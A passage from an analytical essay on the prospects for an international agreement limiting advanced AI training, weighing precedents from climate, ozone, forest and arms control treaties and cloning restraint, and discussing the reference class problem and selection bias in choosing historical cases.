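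Domestic opposition could be weaker than it is for climate. Coal, oil and cattle support whole regions, and their workers vote. Few people train the most advanced AI models, though many investors have money in the companies that do. The leading companies might gain from a limit on development. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention would mainly protect established firms and their profits. That is a fair objection to the policy, but DuPont's hope of profiting from a CFC ban suggests that the prospect of profit could also make the policy easier to pass. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But majorities in many countries have wanted stronger climate policy for years, so public support is only a small advantage.

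### What scientists agree on and what people can see

Climate scientists agree that burning fossil fuels warms the planet and can estimate by how much, but AI researchers disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers cited by Roussel and colleagues, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, a mutual pause becomes stable when the chance of disaster reaches 10%, so the researchers are divided over whether governments could sustain one.

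Tests of AI models can't yet settle the matter. Scholefield and colleagues describe testing as an immature science in which a small change to a question's wording can alter the result, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Righetti, a researcher Scholefield and colleagues discuss, recommends designing tests that would persuade a sceptical official, such as a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon. A persuasive result would come closer to the known danger threshold that made players cooperate in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments.

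The lack of scientific agreement about AI makes coordination harder, though perhaps less than it seems. Scientific consensus on climate change did not produce deep cuts in emissions, and negotiators agreed on the first limits on ozone-depleting chemicals while scientists were still arguing about the cause of the ozone hole.

The comparison is harder to judge on visibility. Anyone can see a burned forest, but a flaw in an AI system may show up only inside the company that built it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was an exception, and more such incidents would make the danger easier to believe in. Tan predicts that these warning shots will not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. But in Grace's game, an accident that raised both governments' estimate of the chance of disaster from 10% to 50% would turn a dilemma into a coordination game. No flood or heatwave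 changes a country's best choice on emissions that sharply. If the accident alarmed only one government, though, the other would still have every reason to continue.

### Checking compliance

Governments can calculate most fossil CO2 from the fuel people buy, and satellites show where forest has been lost. Training an advanced model also leaves large physical traces. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning inspectors can find it, sellers can withhold it and both can count it. A large new data centre may draw a gigawatt, about as much as a big nuclear reactor produces. Satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment, and grid operators know where the power goes.

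From outside, however, nobody can tell what the chips are doing. A data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions. A limit on the number of chips would be easier to check than a limit on their use, but it would give up more benefits. An improved algorithm, which can give the same capability with fewer chips, is even harder for outsiders to see. Some researchers hope to build controls into the hardware that would let the parties to an agreement switch off one another's chips. Finke assumes that these controls won't be ready and that a violator would mainly risk its reputation.

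Delays in detecting cheating also matter more in AI development. Scientists took about six years to expose the illegal CFC-11 emissions, and the ozone layer could tolerate the delay. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint becomes harder to sustain the longer a firm can hide its latest AI, because the firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. A project kept secret for seven months could gain as much time as the United States' entire current lead over China.

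Governments mostly know one another's emissions, but good monitoring has not produced deep cuts because they have promised little. Monitoring could do more for AI if leaders come to see a mutual pause as the best outcome, because each side will then want to pause and will mainly need to know that the other is pausing too. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* calls this assurance the hard part.

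### How fast the technology and the harm arrive

The negotiations that produced Kyoto's targets and the first limits on CFCs each took about two years, more than three times the gap Finke gives between American and Chinese models. In that time the positions of the two countries could change, or a model that seemed out of reach when the talks began could be in use. AI negotiators can't count on having decades to strengthen a weak first agreement. They would need rules they can adjust within months, as the ozone treaty's parties can tighten a schedule without ratifying it again. Countries would also need to be able to leave quickly. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on how fast an outsider could build a large data centre. That is shorter than the notice period in roughly 70% of the 86 agreements he compares it with.

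The slowness of climate change has weakened governments' incentive to act. People pay for emission cuts now, but much of the benefit comes after the ministers who agreed to them have left office, and a little more delay never seems to matter much. If advanced AI could do great harm within a few years, that harm could reach the leaders deciding about it and their own voters. This would give governments a stronger reason to want an agreement, even though the speed of the technology makes one harder to negotiate.

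That reason works only if they believe in the harm beforehand. A warming climate gives repeated, partial warnings, and governments can respond to each. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points out that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe and do better next time. Laboratory games don't settle which of the two effects of speed is stronger, since a seven-week delay reduced cooperation only modestly and no experiment can reproduce an existential catastrophe.

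A country that pauses AI training keeps its chips and engineers and can resume whenever it likes, whereas an old forest takes centuries to grow back. The country therefore gives up less by trying a pause, but it can also break one more easily. A pause does not remove danger that already exists, either. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an AI that is ahead of safety research keeps creating risk until the research catches up.

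The table compares AI with climate and forests. Its most important rows are the gain from cheating and leaders' beliefs about disaster, because these determine which game governments think they are playing.

| Feature of AI | Effect on the chance of a verified limit |
|---|---|
| Few decisive countries and chip makers | Favours it, but less as training gets cheaper |
| Disaster would strike the developer too | Favours it if leaders think disaster is likely enough |
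| Harm could arrive while today's leaders are in office | Favours it if they expect the harm in advance |
| Military and commercial gain from cheating | Hinders it |
| No substitute for a military lead | Hinders it |
| Experts disagree about the danger | Hinders it |
| Capabilities change within months | Hinders it |
| Few rounds left once AGI seems close | Hinders a late agreement more than an early one |
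| Visible accidents | Disputed |
| Pauses that are easy to reverse | Disputed: cheaper to try, easier to break |
| Verification | Disputed: large data centres are easy to find, but their use is hard to check |

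## Arms control and other rival precedents, and how much the choice matters

Weapons treaties are the main rival to climate and forests as a reference class. Their members promised to give up something that could help them in a war, as the parties to a limit on AI training would. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five security arrangements to draw lessons for AI. Four set or verify limits on weapons. The fifth, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is a voluntary scheme for coordinating export controls.

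| Agreement | What members must do | How they check | Prominent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force 1970 | Not build nuclear weapons, unless they already had them | Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Iran's secret programme |
| START treaties, from 1991 | Cap American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | Inspections, satellites, exchange of data | Russia stopped inspections; the last limits expired in 2026 |
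| Biological Weapons Convention, in force 1975 | Not develop, make or keep biological weapons | States report on themselves | A vast Soviet programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, in force 1997 | Destroy existing stocks and make no more | Routine and short-notice inspections | Syria used chemical weapons after joining |

Every row lists a failure because Wasil and colleagues looked for one in each case. That is a sensible way to learn how treaties break down, but it can't show how often they do.

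### Nuclear proliferation and testing

In 1963, President Kennedy said he could imagine 15 to 25 countries having nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine have them, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The NPT probably helped keep the number down, but so did American promises to defend countries such as West Germany and Japan, which gave those countries less reason to build nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

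The IAEA can inspect nuclear sites and report violations, but only the UN Security Council can impose sanctions. An exiled opposition group, not the inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Sanctions followed, and in 2015 Iran agreed to limits and closer monitoring. The United States left that deal in 2018 after a change of government, even though the IAEA was still finding that Iran complied, and Iran then began to exceed the limits.

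NPT members review the treaty about every five years and decide by consensus, as governments do at the climate COPs. The reviews of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without agreement. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) attributes each deadlock to a single regional issue, which in 2026 was Iran. Geo News reported that before the 2026 talks failed, negotiators had dropped the draft's reference to Iran's non-compliance and its call for new American-Russian arms talks. But IAEA inspections don't depend on these conferences, so three failed reviews are weak evidence of whether the treaty still stops countries from building bombs.

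In 1963, after five years of intermittent talks, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They kept testing underground, so they gave up little. France and China did not sign, and France kept testing in the air until 1974 and China until 1980. Governments adopted a complete ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force because the United States, China and several other required states have not ratified it. Even so, North Korea is the only country publicly known to have tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. American officials now allege that China has resumed testing, and the two governments have met quietly to discuss it, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

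### The end of the American and Russian limits

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, let each side station inspectors permanently at certain sites in the other country, where they could examine any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) explains that its last successor, New START, capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, though both countries said they would respect the caps.

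New START expired in February 2026. Russia had offered to keep observing its main limits for a time, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). China has little reason to accept one. It has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000 (Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026)). A freeze would leave China far behind for good. President Trump told an interviewer that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing". A freeze on AI training would also leave China behind, though by much less.

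Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no limits or timetable, and Putin said their declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The earlier treaties may have helped reduce arsenals, even though the limits have since lapsed. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986, by the Federation of American Scientists' estimate, and 12,241 in January 2025. But the decline began five years before START I, and in 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through parallel announcements, without a treaty. The end of the Cold War made both the cuts and the treaties easier, so START's effect is as hard to isolate as the Paris Agreement's.

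### Chemical and biological weapons

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request an inspection of another member, which can't refuse it and may get only 12 hours' notice. No government used this power in the treaty's first quarter-century. Even so, by July 2023 members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Investigators established that Syria went on using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. Members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia blocked stronger measures at the Security Council.

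The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. The Soviet Union helped to write it, then ran a secret programme, Biopreparat, from 1973 until 1991. The programme employed more than 50,000 people and produced large quantities of anthrax and smallpox. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, because the Biological Weapons Convention, which lacks it, suffered the largest breach. They are probably right that inspections would have made Biopreparat harder to hide. But the convention lacks inspections partly because biological work is hard to inspect. When the United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, its ambassador argued that a country could still hide weapons work at undeclared sites. Missile silos are much easier to find. Treaties with strong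 verification may therefore do better partly because they cover weapons that are easier to monitor, and inspections might achieve less where monitoring is harder.

Inspectors sometimes catch cheats, as in 1992, when the IAEA found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match the samples. But exiles exposed Iran's nuclear programme, a defector exposed the Soviet bioweapons programme Biopreparat, and independent scientists exposed illegal CFC-11 emissions. An AI treaty that relied only on official inspectors would miss sources like these, so protecting whistleblowers inside AI companies could matter as much as giving inspectors access to data centres.

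### What the nuclear analogy is good for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy point out that a nuclear weapon is a narrow military device, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, but companies lead in AI. Software is also harder to detect than uranium, and AI has had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima, as Chesterman also argued.

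Hatz answers that the analogy can be useful even if AI and nuclear weapons differ greatly. It supplies concepts such as deterrence and examples of what to avoid. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead. One study in the review infers that rivals will reject any AI proposal that locks in one country's advantage. The plan also makes ambitious ideas easier to take seriously, because it shows that serious people once proposed giving up a national monopoly on the most powerful weapon in existence.

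This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but not to forecast from it. A proposal can be worth discussing even if nothing like it has succeeded, but a success rate is informative only if the past cases resemble the new one. The review also left out works that discuss the analogy without making recommendations, so it would probably have excluded a researcher who concluded that the analogy teaches nothing. It is therefore better evidence of how researchers use the analogy than of how often it helps.

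None of the treaties Finke surveyed defines the conditions under which its restrictions would become unnecessary. Several let a member leave after "extraordinary events", usually with three to six months' notice. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. That treaty is one of the closest precedents for a limit on AI, because for 30 years the two superpowers had restricted missile defences, a technology that neither had fully developed and that might have given one of them an advantage. Restricting missile defences was easier because they did not work very well.

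Another close precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the size and total tonnage of battleships. It lapsed in 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it would withdraw. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies built more of them. A cap on the computing power used in training would give developers a similar reason to put their effort into better algorithms.

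Finke proposes an initial five-year term for an AI agreement, during which a new organisation would work out when it would be safe to relax the agreement's limits. If governments could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The ozone negotiators committed to research in 1985 and to limits in 1987. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for that order, so the limits would have to come first.

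### Restraint without much treaty law

Some technologies have stayed largely unused without a global treaty. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and many countries soon banned human cloning. A 1998 protocol forbids the practice in the European states that have ratified it, but the UN has only a non-binding declaration from 2005. Nobody has shown that a cloned human has been born, even though Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018.

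Governments mostly rejected cloning people, and they gave up little by doing so. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, few parents would accept such odds, and infertile couples had other options. Cloning people also offered armies and companies almost nothing. Cloning embryos for medical research looked much more valuable and might have been profitable, and governments could not agree on it. The UN set out to write a binding treaty, but some countries insisted on banning research cloning as well as the cloning of people, while Britain, China and others refused to give it up.

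Grace considers genetic modification of people a stronger example. She argues that it would make countries more competitive, yet hardly any have pursued it, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of embryos that became babies. But a government would wait at least 20 years for any benefit. That makes it easier to forgo than a technology that could change the balance of power while the government is still in office.

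Countries do sometimes give up a technology at significant cost, as Italy and Germany did with nuclear power. Italy shut its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and Germany closed its last ones in 2023. Both had to replace the electricity, often with fossil fuels or imports. But they could buy those substitutes, and no rival gained a decisive lead as a result.

There is little evidence about whether governments will restrain a technology when the gains from it are enormous. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) points out that few technologies have ever been able to raise output tenfold, so governments have hardly ever tried to regulate one. Its nearest example is England during the Industrial Revolution, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and banned machinery exports. The bans largely failed to stop the technology from spreading. But England was trying to keep the machines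 for itself, not agreeing with other countries to do without them, so the example is more relevant to American export controls on chips than to a joint limit on training.

### How long agreements took

People also use precedents to estimate how long an agreement on AI would take. The table below starts from an early scientific warning about each problem. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that CFCs could destroy ozone. The US National Academy of Sciences published the Charney report on warming from CO2 in 1979 and Norman Myers's survey of tropical forest clearing in 1980. In the Franck Report of June 1945, scientists working on the American atomic bomb predicted a nuclear arms race.

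Each treaty is dated to when governments adopted or signed it. The figures for the declines come from the WMO, the Global Carbon Project, the FAO and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

| Problem | Warning | First binding cut | Start of a lasting decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 1974 (Molina and Rowland) | 1987 (Montreal Protocol) | About 2000, in ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica (WMO) |
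| Climate | 1979 (Charney report) | 1997 (Kyoto Protocol) | None yet in fossil emissions (Global Carbon Project) |
| Forests | 1980 (Myers) | None | After the 1990s, in yearly deforestation (FAO) |
| Long-range nuclear weapons | 1945 (Franck Report) | 1991 (START I, Outlook India) | After 1986, in all warheads (FAS) |

Ozone is the only case in which a warning led to a binding cut and then to a lasting decline. Deforestation slowed without a binding limit, and the number of warheads began falling before START I. Even the 13 years between the ozone treaty and the decline over Antarctica mostly reflect how long CFCs stay in the air.

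The intervals also depend on the starting point. Kyoto came 18 years after the Charney report, but 101 years after the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius first calculated the warming effect of CO2, and nine years after the climate scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that warming had begun. The choice of arms control agreement matters just as much. START I came 46 years after the Franck Report, while the ban on open-air nuclear tests came nine years after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and alarmed the public.

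The number of parties seems to make some difference to how long negotiations take. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to produce a 38% cut, though it also covered far more subjects. The United States and Russia negotiated New START in about a year, with 15 years of experience under START I to draw on. An American-Chinese agreement on AI would also have only two parties, so it could be quick too, but its negotiators would not have a tested inspection system to copy.

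### The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many classes at once, and the classes can have very different success rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn, the logician known for his diagrams, described it in the 19th century. In his invented example, nine in ten English people who live in Madeira become less healthy, while nine in ten people with tuberculosis benefit from living there. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. Moving to Madeira looks bad for him if we use the statistics for English people, but good if we use those for people with tuberculosis.

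A record of English tuberculosis patients in Madeira would give the best answer, but there may be too few of them. A narrower class resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer examples. For AI, the ideal class would be verified agreements in which two rival powers limited a technology valuable to both their armies and their economies. Hardly any such agreements exist, so forecasters have to use broader classes and decide how much weight to give each one.

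Suppose past agreements succeeded 10% of the time on environmental problems like climate and 30% on weapons, while restraint succeeded 60% of the time for technologies like cloning. These rates are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

| Weight on environment, weapons, cloning | Estimated chance of success for AI |
|---|---|
| One-third each | 33% |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 21% |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 46% |

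The second estimate is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.1 × 60 = 21. Reversing the weights more than doubles it, so two people who agree on every fact about the past could still disagree this much about AI.

Whether the difference matters depends on the decision. Suppose a serious attempt to negotiate takes 1 unit of money and political effort. If success is worth 10 units, the expected benefit is 2.1 units at a 21% chance of success and 4.6 at 46%, so the attempt is worthwhile either way. If success is worth only 3 units, the expected benefit is 0.63 or 1.38, so the attempt is worthwhile only at the higher chance, and the answer depends on the choice of weights. People who think an AI catastrophe would be extremely bad therefore have less reason to argue about the reference class when deciding whether to try. The estimate matters more to a government choosing between a treaty and another use of the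 same money and effort, such as defending itself against AI-enabled attacks.

Success rates depend on how one counts cases. Washington and Moscow signed START I, START II, a looser 2002 treaty on deployed warheads, and New START. START II never took effect, so one could count three successes in four attempts, or treat the series as a single case that ended in failure in 2026.

### Which cases people remember

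Writers on AI governance choose very different precedents. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that Verity Harding's book on AI draws on the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the internet, whereas the historian Waqar Zaidi studies aviation and atomic energy. Each choice may suit the author's purpose, but none was random, and famous cases are unlikely to be typical.

The bias can be large. Suppose governments have made 100 attempts to restrain dangerous technologies and 20 succeeded. If historians write about half of the successes but only a tenth of the failures, a reader will find ten successes and eight failures, and conclude that restraint works about 56% of the time, when the true rate is 20%. If historians prefer dramatic failures, and write about half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, the reader will find two successes and 40 failures, a rate of about 5%.

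Picking cases by their outcome also distorts conclusions about causes. Barbara Geddes showed in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990) that a cause that seems obvious in selected cases can disappear in a fuller sample. Someone who studied only successful treaties might notice that most had strong leaders and conclude that leadership explained their success, without checking how many failed negotiations had strong leaders too.

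A government that quietly decides against building a weapon may leave almost no record for historians to study, and so may officials who abandon talks before announcing them. These missing cases include both successes and failures, so it's unclear whether the known record makes restraint look easier or harder than it is. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) adds technologies that civilisations could have invented but didn't, such as the wheel in Mesoamerica. These examples add little evidence about restraint, because a society that never thought of using a technology didn't choose to forgo it.

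### Reasoning from causes instead

An alternative to calculating a success rate from past agreements is to ask what made them hold or fail, and whether those conditions apply to AI. Forecasters then don't have to decide whether AI is "like" climate or "like" nuclear weapons. For example, if China is reluctant to accept a nuclear freeze because it is behind, its reluctance is relevant to AI even though warheads and AI models differ in other ways. A single well-documented case can also be useful here, even though it is almost useless for calculating a rate.

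But people infer the causes from the same few cases. The ozone treaty's success has six plausible causes, and one case can't show which were necessary. It is also easy to adjust a causal explanation to fit the outcome. Someone who believes that verification makes treaties last could say New START worked because of its inspections and ended because they were suspended. Yet the Biological Weapons Convention, which never had inspections, is still in force.

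Plausible causal reasoning can also be badly wrong. Kennedy and his advisers knew that nuclear bombs were becoming easier to build and that many governments had reasons to want them, but they underestimated how well alliances, pressure and the NPT would limit proliferation.

Splitting a forecast into steps can also mislead. Suppose an AI treaty requires five things to happen, and a forecaster gives each a 70% chance if the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying them gives 17%. At 80% each, the result is 33%, so a ten-point error in every estimate nearly doubles or halves the answer. The forecaster may also overlook other ways governments could reach the same result. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* gets its figure by multiplying ten such estimates, including the chance that people don't deliberately slow AI down.

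*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI as chips spread to more countries, companies learn to train models across scattered sites, and AI takes over more of AI research. Each change would plausibly make limits on AI harder to enforce. But the paper concedes that nobody knows how far chips can spread before control becomes impossible, and that people may discover the threshold only after passing it. The argument is a good reason to think delay is risky, but it doesn't establish how many years are left.

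Forecasters can use base rates to catch some of these errors. If a causal account of AI implies that a treaty is nearly certain to succeed or fail, the forecaster can apply the same account to New START, the Biological Weapons Convention and the ozone treaty to see how often it is right. An account that would have predicted failure for all three is probably too pessimistic about AI. The check works only if the forecaster chooses the test cases before knowing what the account predicts, which is difficult with cases this famous.
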